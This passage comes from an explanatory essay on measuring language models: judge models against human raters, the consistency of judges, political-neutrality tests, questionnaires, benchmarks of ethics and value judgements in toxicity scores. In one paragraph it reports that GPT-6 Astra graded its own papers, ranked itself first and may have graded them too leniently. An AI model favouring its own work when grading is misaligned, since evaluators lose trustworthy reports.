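| Whether a summary of Java code covers the content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Whether a commit message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Whether a commit message says why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| How readable the code is | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

People beat the judge in all nine comparisons that use the second column of figures, which is the fairer one. The gap was only 0.03 for explaining why a change was made, and the readability gap could be due to chance because that benchmark has just 124 pieces of code. If the judge is compared with the first column instead, it seems to beat people in the last two rows.

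Language models looked most impressive as judges on items that people disputed, but selecting items for disagreement guarantees that the human raters will do badly on them. He and colleagues picked out summaries to which three raters had given three different scores for content. On these summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's alpha with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' alpha with one another was about zero. Similarly, if someone picks the days on which two thermometers gave different readings, a third thermometer will probably be closer to their average than they are to each other, even if it is no more accurate.

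To test this explanation, they treated one human rater as the judge and scored that rater on the summaries where the other two disagreed. These human judges beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. On the same summaries, GPT-4 Turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30. Since ordinary raters beat the baseline by more than the model did, the model's apparent superiority comes from how the summaries were picked.

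The same effect puts model judges at a disadvantage on items where people were unanimous. The human baseline on those items is 1, the maximum, by construction, so a model judge can only match it or score lower. The comparisons over all items are the fairest, and in those the model judges mostly scored below the human baseline.

Newer models didn't close the gap. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine several verdicts from a smaller model. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. The two combined methods did well on readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46 against the human baseline of 0.40, but one of them scored −0.04 on whether commit messages explained why a change was made. The three large models used prompts from the original studies, so better prompts might have helped. The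 study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or other more recent models.

Forced choice could also explain part of the shortfall. Each person gave one score per item, so someone who hesitated between 3 and 4 had to pick one. If a model judge was split between the same two scores but usually picked the other one, agreement would fall even if it interpreted the code the same way.

For evaluators who need a single figure, He and colleagues propose a score on which 0 is what a random scorer would get and 1 is the level of agreement among people. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree. For half of the commit messages, people disagreed about whether the message explained why the change was made, but these messages receive only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes sense if the disagreement is mostly noise, but if it comes from different ideas of what a good explanation is, the score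 gives least weight to the cases where replacing people with a model matters most.

### Consistency from one run to the next

A judge model should at least give the same verdict when it judges the same work twice. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unusually hard material. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The scientists who wrote those papers had proposed the ideas for the follow-ups, which nobody had published as far as they knew. They also set conditions for success, which became rubrics covering whether the work was honest, complete and good enough. None of the 135 submissions passed every item.

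Two judge models each graded the same 52 submissions four times as a test of consistency. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. But Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single rubric items. It repeated its rating of the scientists' conditions in all four runs 94.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

The results differ because a submission has to pass every item at a stage. One changed verdict will fail a submission that had passed every item, but makes no difference to one that fails ten others. Lee and colleagues think that Opus 5.5 more often changed its verdict on items that decided the outcome. Evaluators should therefore test the consistency of the result they will publish, since consistent verdicts on single items don't guarantee it.

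A model judge can also be consistent because it is harsh. GPT-6 Astra never rated any of the 52 submissions both honest and complete, so its decisions on that combination agreed 100% of the time, as would those of a program that failed everything. The customer-service judge in Im's study, by contrast, was consistent largely because it passed nearly every conversation.

Running the same judge repeatedly also misses most of the uncertainty. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support, reports noise of 0.095 between repeated runs of one judge and 1.439 between different judges, about 15 times as much. The average of a hundred runs of one judge would be very stable, but another judge might not reproduce it.

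Lee and colleagues then compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with the scientists' opinions. Each scientist read and commented on three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper, and the researchers split the comments into separate criticisms. When the rubric covered a criticism, they checked whether GPT-6 Astra agreed with it.

| What the scientist was asked | Criticisms the rubric covered | Covered criticisms on which the judge agreed |
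|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal? | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 97% | 80% |
| Is it close to the original in quality and impact? | 89% | 69% |

Agreement fell as the questions moved from stated conditions to scientific merit. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The model judge gave the paper good marks on both relevant rubric items because it contained detailed comparisons with earlier methods. The scientist accepted that the comparisons were there but thought they didn't support the argument.

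The test behind the perfect score in the first row had little chance of revealing a judge that was too harsh, because the comparison was with experts' criticisms and no submission in the study met the scientists' standard. The test also didn't cover the judge's grading of its own papers. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents, and by its own grading it came first, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the honesty check. The scientists reviewed papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra may well have written the best papers, but the study can't rule out that it graded them too leniently.

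### Testing a rubric on known behaviour

An evaluator can learn more by testing the judge on material with known properties, much as De Luc tested thermometers in mixtures of hot and cold water. The evaluator can instruct a language model to behave in a particular way, predict which scores should rise or fall, and have the judge score the model's outputs without access to the instruction.

Huang and colleagues used this method on their rubric for emotional support. One of its qualities is *advice restraint*, which means not rushing to give advice when the user wants to be heard. If the rubric measures restraint, a model told to offer solutions at once should lose points for restraint, and lose fewer points for other qualities, such as remembering what the user said earlier. The judge's rankings matched 13 of the 16 predictions. If each prediction had an independent 50% chance of being right,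 13 or more would be right only about 1% of the time.

A similar experiment in the same study tested advice restraint, on which GPT-5 had scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a 10-point scale. The average over all nine qualities almost hid this drop because it fell by only 0.32. The researchers then told GPT-5 to reflect and validate the user's feelings instead of advising, unless the user asked for advice. Its score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, but by only 1.67 with GPT-5.4 and 1.50 with GLM-5. All three judges gave higher scores after the instruction, but the main judge's increase was more than twice as large as either of the others. An evaluator could therefore use these judges to find out whether an instruction helped, but not to decide whether a model had reached a required score, such as 8.

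Tests of this kind are inexpensive, and they can expose a rubric that mostly rewards length or fluency. But a model under instruction tends to exaggerate, and a judge that detects constant advice may miss a single piece given too early. The evaluator also has to assume that the instruction produced the intended behaviour. The test cannot show that restraint is good support, since some people who describe a problem want a solution and would give the restrained model a lower score.

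### Judges that share a bias

Huang and colleagues argue that trust in a judge can't depend on agreement with people when people agree so little among themselves. They rely on several other kinds of evidence, including agreement among judge models from different developers. Four judges scored 74 real conversations in which one person supported another, and Claude's rankings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with those of the other three. The judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Participants mostly gave ratings near the top of a five-point scale, which makes correlations hard to detect, and Huang and colleagues estimate agreement between people at only about 0.45. Even so, if how the supported person feels is part of what makes support good, agreement among four models can't replace asking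 that person.

Agreement among judges is good evidence that they are right only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time about whether a reply is harmful. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on 68% of replies, and a majority of the five is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every reply, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Language models probably share some mistakes, because they have learned from much of the same text and often from one another's outputs. In the study of emotional support, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also helped write the test scenarios and proposed new criteria for the rubric, so any bias it has could affect the result in several ways.

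Judges can also agree because they have all seen the same misleading material. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of customer service agents tested in conversations where a language model plays the customer. These simulations are less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Judges may therefore agree perfectly about the simulated conversations and all be wrong about how the agent would treat real customers.

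Many evaluators don't report agreement, even though it is weaker evidence. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The sample was chosen to cover known problems, so the proportion may be higher than in the field as a whole. Caban checked the coding with three language models from different developers, and all four raters, Caban included, agreed closely on which papers lacked a statistic (alpha 0.834). They agreed less on whether each paper's statistic was complete and suited its design, with the share of papers each rater faulted ranging from 61% to 84%. Here too, the models were a better substitute for a person on the question that anyone could settle by searching the paper.

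### Where a judge model is good enough

The case for using a judge model is strongest when a person could check the criterion against the text. Examples include whether a reply tells the 28-year-old that the life expectancy figure covers only untreated patients, and whether the numbers in a scientific paper match its logs. If the judge is wrong, a reader can usually show the mistake by pointing to the passage. Using judge models to compare two versions of a system is also defensible, provided that judge models from different developers show a change in the same direction and the evaluator puts little weight on the size of the change.

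To estimate how common a behaviour is, an evaluator can combine a model judge's ratings with a smaller number of human ratings. Suppose the judge calls 12% of 10,000 replies condescending. People then rate a random 500 and find 16% condescending, while the judge's figure for the same 500 is 11%. The judge's figure is 5 percentage points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 17%. A method called *prediction-powered inference* makes this correction and calculates its uncertainty. It can remove a bias that all model judges share, because the correction comes from people. But Guerdan and colleagues point out that it treats each human rating as correct. If the 16% depends on how undecided raters chose, the corrected estimate does too.

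The 500 replies have to be a random sample, so that people also rate some replies on which the model judges all agreed. Sending people only the replies on which several judges disagree would save money, but it would miss every reply that all the judges misread in the same way.

Agreement with a gold label is weak evidence that a judge model can assess a quality such as tact, because several verdicts are reasonable and the label may depend on how undecided raters happened to choose. The evidence is weaker still if the judge and the tested model come from the same developer, or if the evaluator highlights the judge's results on disputed items without comparing them with those of a human in the same role. If the quality is a reader's response, such as whether a reply reassures frightened patients, the evaluator has to ask some of those readers. A judge model can still check whether the reply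 recommended an echocardiogram.

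## Can political neutrality or moral quality be scored?

A frightened patient can say whether a reply reassured them, but nobody has the same authority to say whether a reply about abortion is neutral. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion may both find it slanted, in opposite directions. Developers have still had to score neutrality. In July 2025 the White House ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", and within four months OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a test of political bias.

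### Four definitions of neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests single replies to about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. In the neutral question about the Mexican border, the user asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative one, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without a good reason.

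The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the replies that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 200 were political, up to 2% of the political replies could be biased under that estimate.

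Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares two replies instead. The evaluator asks a model for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, such as arguments for Democratic and then Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the test now hardly separates the highest-scoring models.

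Pairing requires someone to decide which requests are counterparts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights, and checks whether a model's tone is as consistent as its helpfulness. A historian who thought one of those presidents achieved much more than the other would consider equal praise a distortion.

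The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans which way the answers leaned. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and better.

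An answer can avoid any slant by saying nothing useful, so Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, add a requirement that people on both sides like it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on each side of an issue. They discard every reply that another reply beats with one side without doing worse with the other. From those that remain, they choose the one with the smallest gap,

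|s₁ − s₂|.

A study of 7,434 Americans tested this definition on 20 issues. Averaged over the issues, Grok's ordinary replies scored 0.60 with the conservative side and 0.61 with the liberal side. GPT-5.4's replies, written in a fixed format with a short paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 and 0.69. The gap between the sides was 0.01 in both cases, but the two-paragraph replies scored higher with both sides. They also came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues.

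This balance lowered people's approval surprisingly little, since even replies that simply took their own side scored only about 0.75. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the reply included both sides. One participant rejected balance altogether, writing about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

Neutrality in this sense depends on the population as well as the reply, so the same reply can stop being neutral if public opinion changes. The definition is also based on approval rather than truth. Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push replies towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

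### How one model can pass and fail

Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has had a different result on almost every kind of test.

| What the evaluator asked | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Does it help both sides equally well? (Anthropic) | Yes, in 96% of pairs |
| Do readers see a slant in its answers? (Hall) | Yes, the most left-wing of the major models |
| Do both sides approve equally? (Stray and colleagues) | Almost exactly, but other models' replies were more popular |
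| How does it answer a survey of American voters? (*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*) | More conservatively than other models, though still on the Democratic side |

The reader ratings come from Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), an update to the earlier study. The survey result comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). The studies used different versions of Grok, and Hall doesn't name the version, so some of the conflict may come from changes to the model. But the results would be compatible even if the versions were identical. Hall asked direct questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model that answers "yes" will look left-wing to many readers, but it might also write equally good essays for and against the death penalty when asked. Anthropic's test consists largely of such requests.

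The tests would also give different results for a model that politely refused every political request. OpenAI would count the refusals as bias. Readers looking for a slant wouldn't find one, but Stray and colleagues point out that such a reply might still not win much approval. Even evaluators who use the same basic procedure can disagree about refusals. Anthropic looks for helpful engagement with both requests, while *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's method and counted two matching refusals as even-handed.

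Evaluators cannot use any of these tests to determine when a model should take a side. Hall recalls that in 2024, when asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, Google's Gemini said it was up to each person to decide. Stray and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. But users freely mix the two kinds of question. If a model makes a weaker case against a climate policy than for it, the model may be biased or the available evidence may be lopsided, and its even-handedness score would be the same either way.

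### Judges, languages and wording

Both companies rely on judge models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%, and concludes that the models were more consistent. However, most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. The six tested models had an average pass rate of about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%. Agreement of 92% is therefore a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 85% is barely above chance if the human graders passed pairs about as often.

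The judges also applied the rubric differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges' scores differed most for Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judge models grade the same pairs and got even-handedness rates from 85.9% to 97.2%, so a company could raise its score by changing the judge. The 11-point range is wider than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in Anthropic's results.

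Models may also be poor at recognising slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. Hall reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

The three judges in *Clash of Languages* did agree that all 11 tested models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. The imbalances they found favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Judge models of emotional support similarly agreed on the direction of a change but not its size.

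Amayuelas and colleagues also measured neutrality without a judge. They had each model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, on each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages. For each model, a simple classifier learned to separate the "for" and "against" passages, then placed the neutral ones on a scale between them. Of the variation in where neutral passages fell, 88% was among the ten passages for the same model, language and topic, each of which came from a differently worded request. One reply is therefore a very poor guide to where a model stands. The remaining 12% was systematic. The language of the request and its interaction with the topic accounted for 62% of this systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12%, so an English-only test would miss most of it.

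### What the American order requires

Hall complained in late 2025 that the July order didn't explain how to define or measure ideological bias. The order tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rule concerns what developers intend and disclose, and an even-handedness score is only indirect evidence of either. For example, a model could lean left because of its training data without anyone intending it.

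In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to judge compliance mostly from documents the vendor supplies, such as a usage policy and a description of the model and its evaluations, and from a channel for users to report problems. The guidance sets no common test or passing score. This avoids making one contested definition of neutrality official, but it lets a vendor choose the test its model does best on.

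### Giving models human questionnaires

Many researchers have tried to measure a model's values more directly by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, offers four degrees of agreement for each of 62 statements and converts the answers into a position on an economic and a social axis. Others have used personality inventories or opinion polls. Researchers like these instruments because they are cheap and human results are available for comparison.

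Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that a model's position on the Political Compass Test may mean little. The test has no neutral option, and models often declined to pick an answer, so most researchers had added instructions that forced them to choose. Models gave substantively different answers without these instructions. Their answers also changed with how they were forced to choose, with small changes in wording, and when they could reply in their own words, as they do for users. The models in that study are now old, but the variation with wording in *Clash of Languages* suggests that the problem persists in newer ones.

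Instructions can also change what the questionnaire measures. In the voter survey on which Grok scored as the most conservative, the researchers told each model to answer as an American voter. The answers may show how a model portrays a typical voter, which may differ from how it discusses immigration with a user.

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make a more general objection. Psychologists select the questions in a personality test by studying how people's answers vary together. A common model of an answer is

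Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the trait, αᵢ is a constant for that question, λᵢ shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Invariance here means that α and λ are the same for all the groups that a researcher compares. Among people, the trait of extraversion makes someone more likely to agree with "I am outgoing" and less likely to agree with "I am quiet". A model that tends to agree with any statement will agree with both. Its answers then depend on a habit of agreeing, and there's no reason to think they reveal extraversion.

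A model that gives the same answer to every question can still score close to an average person on a personality test. Test makers reverse the scoring of half the statements, so "strongly agree" counts as 5 for "outgoing" and 1 for "quiet", which averages to 3. Human averages on the five traits of one standard test range from 2.89 to 3.66. Random answers would also often score close to these averages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests a similar problem in politics, where small models may often score near the centre of the Political Compass because they respond only weakly to what the statements say.

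Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should either check whether a human test works on models before interpreting the score or build new tests for models. They don't claim to prove that models lack personalities. A researcher who treats values as dispositions could accept this and still use questionnaires, but the scores would be of little use unless they predicted something besides answers to other questionnaires. If a model's answers about honesty predicted how often it misled users under pressure, for example, the questionnaire would be useful whether or not the model had anything like a human trait.

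Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, uses human surveys for a more modest purpose, which is to describe whose answers a model's answers resemble. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality. Johnson's World Values Benchmark turns its questions into prompts, works out how probable each possible answer is for the model, and averages over several paraphrases. A further step corrects for the model's preference for certain answer words regardless of the question. The result is a distribution of answers, which Johnson compares with each country's using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One form of it is

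D = Σ pₐ ln(pₐ ÷ qₐ),

where pₐ is the share of people who give answer a and qₐ is the model's probability for it. Suppose that 80% of people in a country answer "no" and 20% "yes". A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a divergence of 0.19, and one that gives 78% and 22% has a divergence of about 0.001.

The paraphrases are useful because a question's wording can change a model's answer. Johnson shows that PaLM, a Google model from 2022, answered differently when the survey's question about the importance of religion asked how *unimportant* it was. The tested model's distribution of answers on whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbours was closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from that of the Netherlands. These results are for an early model and are weak evidence about current ones.

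The method keeps disagreement that an average would hide, and Johnson intends it to reveal a model's values without prescribing any. However, better statistics wouldn't remove the difference between a population and a model. If 20% of a population answers "yes", people disagree, but a model is a single system, and the 20% probability it gives "yes" may reflect uncertainty about which word comes next. A close match with a country also doesn't make an answer right. Someone who thinks prejudice against gay neighbours is wrong will still object to it in a model, even if many Russians share it.

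### Is there an answer key for ethics?

Some researchers want to score whether a model's answers are actually right. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, first circulated in 2022, Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argue that nobody can build such a benchmark.

1. A benchmark scores outputs by comparing them with answers that its makers treat as correct.
2. For a benchmark of ethics, the correct answers would have to be moral truths.
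3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths, and those who believe in them disagree about what they are.
4. Evaluators who ask the public instead find out only what people believe to be right.
5. A benchmark built on those beliefs measures agreement with the people surveyed, and calling the result "ethics" is a mistake.

LaCroix and Luccioni apply this argument to the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should hit when it couldn't avoid everyone. The choices are informative about people, but they don't show whom the car should hit. Philosophers invented such dilemmas to test moral theories and never meant them to have an agreed solution. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to speak of "values" rather than "ethics", because anyone who claims that a model has good values can expect to be asked whose values they are.

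The argument seems right about hard dilemmas and about any single score for how ethical a model is, but it is less convincing against tests of easy cases. An evaluator can fail a model that helps a user poison a neighbour without settling the nature of moral truth, because giving that help is wrong under almost every moral theory. Such extreme cases can serve as fixed points, as the freezing and boiling of water did for early thermometers. But an evaluator can't use them to rank two models that both refuse to help the poisoner, and widely shared moral judgements can be wrong, as they were when most people accepted slavery.

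### Scoring the reasons

People who disagree on the verdict may still agree on what a good answer should take into account. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that has memorised approved answers may perform well on familiar questions and badly on new ones.

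They see three obstacles to measuring competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without engaging in it. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. And a model used around the world has to serve people with different moral standards. To address the problem of imitation, they recommend unusual cases that resemble familiar ones only on the surface. Suppose a man wants to donate sperm so that his son can have a child. A competent reply might discuss what it would mean for the child's genetic father to also be the grandfather. A reply that warned against incest would suggest that the model had matched the case to a familiar taboo.

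An evaluator can extend this idea by changing one detail at a time. Suppose a user asks whether to keep a grim prognosis from a parent. The parent's first name shouldn't affect the advice, but the parent's request to know everything should. The evaluator can count how often each change alters the advice without deciding what the best advice is. This is harder when people dispute whether a detail is relevant. For example, the eldest son's wishes would weigh heavily in some families but be irrelevant in others.

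*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) scores moral reasoning with rubrics. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts, such as whether the reasoning includes an important consideration or weighs a trade-off. Two philosophers who would give opposite advice might accept many of the same criteria, so this approach reduces the disagreement. But the weights still reflect somebody's view of what matters most. The rubrics also apply to the reasoning a model writes down, which may not be what produced its answer, so a model could get most of the points by fluently imitating moral reasoning.

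### Testing a model against its maker's rules

Developers can publish a description of how their models should behave, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec and Anthropic with its constitution. An evaluator can then check whether a reply complies with the document without deciding whether the document is morally right. This resembles the prescriptive annotation that works well for content policies.

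In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how far model specs settle hard cases. They generated scenarios in which a model had to favour one legitimate value over another, and compared the replies of 12 leading models. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models were much more likely to break OpenAI's own rules in scenarios with strong divergence, which made such divergence a useful warning sign. Often the rules themselves were at fault. For example, a model can't always fully obey both a rule to assume that users mean well and a rule to prevent harm.

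Three judge models from different developers then read the specification and decided whether replies complied with it. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was only 0.42. People judging hate speech with detailed guidelines had reached 0.78, although their cases weren't built to be difficult. The models sometimes disagreed because they interpreted the same passage differently, so a "compliance rate" for such cases would depend on which judge the company used.

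A company could probably raise agreement among judges by adding examples and saying which principle takes priority when two conflict. If it decided that a model must never state the lethal dose of a medicine, any competent judge could check a reply for the number. A model that always withheld the number would score 100% for compliance, even though a nurse who needed it to keep a patient safe might think the model had done the wrong thing.

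## Can a score be objective if its definition contains a value judgement?

A judge model can correctly identify every reply that contains a lethal dose, even if a nurse objects to the rule it applies. The value judgement in the rule doesn't necessarily make it less objective than the checking. Scientists also make value judgements when they decide what to study and how much evidence to require, and few people think physics or medicine loses its objectivity as a result. A value judgement in a definition may be no worse for objectivity than these, or it may be a different kind of problem.

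### Three judgements in a toxicity score

Perspective API is a free service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers used it to moderate comments, and AI developers used it to filter training data and test models. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. The service will close at the end of December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

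Values first affected the choice of what to measure. Jigsaw built a tool to score comments for rudeness at a time of public alarm about online harassment. It could have built one to detect polite falsehoods instead. Someone who cares more about falsehoods may regret that choice, but it gives them no reason to think the scores are wrong.

The second judgement is where to draw the line between toxic and harmless. Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*. Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis may be mistaken, so how much evidence they should ask for depends on how bad each mistake would be. Richard Rudner made this argument in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas revived it. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova gives the example that fairly little evidence can be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks.

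For a comment filter, let p be the probability that a comment is toxic, M the cost of leaving a toxic comment up and F the cost of removing a harmless one. Removing the comment is the cheaper bet when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If removing a harmless comment is as bad as leaving up a toxic one, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 implies that removing the harmless comment is about 2.3 times as bad. Researchers have used both thresholds with Perspective, often without weighing the two mistakes. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about abuse through technology, used 0.5 because earlier studies had. Hartmann and colleagues found that many papers don't report their threshold.

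The formula also requires a probability, and Perspective's scores aren't real probabilities. Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about an 11% chance on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic. A moderator there who thought 0.7 was a cautious threshold would be removing mostly harmless comments at that score.

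Evaluators can make a value judgement through their choice of metric, even if they never set a threshold. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out that using plain accuracy means treating a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never diagnosed it could come close to the 99.8% accuracy one real app advertises. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify the level, so the companies that sell them have to make the first judgement about what is appropriate.

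The third judgement is in the definition. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Calling a comment "disrespectful" presupposes a standard for how people ought to treat one another. Someone with a different standard might find a courteous argument for expelling a minority more toxic than any amount of swearing. A classifier that never made a mistake would remove the problem of inductive risk, because there would be no errors to weigh, but it would still apply Jigsaw's standard.

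### The case for keeping mixed claims

"Chatbot A is more toxic than chatbot B" is therefore a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense. Her example is "long commutes are associated with lower well-being", which requires someone to decide what it means for a life to go well.

1. The value judgement in a mixed claim is different from the others that affect science. A researcher could set aside every moral consideration about what to study, how to treat subjects and how much evidence to require, and the claim would still presuppose a view of well-being.
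2. Scientists shouldn't try to purge mixed claims, because the attempt only moves the value judgement elsewhere and wastes what scientists have learned about values from studying the facts.
3. Mixed claims carry two dangers. In *imposition*, researchers build in a view that the people they study have good reason to reject. In *inattention*, they don't notice that they have made a value judgement.
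4. The usual safeguards don't prevent either. Rival research groups can criticise one another for years without examining their values, and a ban on letting values affect findings would exclude mixed claims by definition.
5. Mixed claims can still be objective if their value judgements have gone through a suitable public process.

An example illustrates the fourth step. A researcher who measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are can never find that a constant complainer's life is going well, because the definition rules out that finding however honestly the researcher treats the data.

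The process in the last step has three rules. Researchers should state their value judgements, check whether the finding holds under a rival view, and, if it doesn't, open the choice to the people it affects. Alexandrova calls the result *procedural objectivity*, because it depends on how people reached the definition. The second rule can prevent a lot of argument. For example, if an evaluator scores three chatbots under two definitions of toxicity and the same one comes out most toxic both times, the evaluator can report that finding without settling which definition is right.

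| Share of replies counted as toxic | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic means rude | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Toxic means hostile to a social group | 4% | 1% | 3% |

A is more toxic than B on both definitions, so people who disagree about what "toxic" means can still accept that result. The definitions rank B and C differently, so people have to choose one before they can accept a ranking of those two. This has happened in well-being research, where higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends on the measure.

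Alexandrova's example of the third rule is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. The final measure combined people's reports of happiness and life satisfaction with facts such as life expectancy.

### Putting the value judgement in an "if"

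Alexandrova takes an older proposal from the philosopher Ernest Nagel for making mixed claims safe. A scientist can replace "model A is more harmful than model B" with "if harm means X, model A is more harmful than model B". Someone who thinks X is a bad definition of harm can still accept the second sentence.

Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition. The public disagrees about it, and nobody can test every candidate, since well-being has been variously understood as pleasure, knowledge of God or a meditative state. Leaving the choice to philosophers would waste scientists' expertise. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

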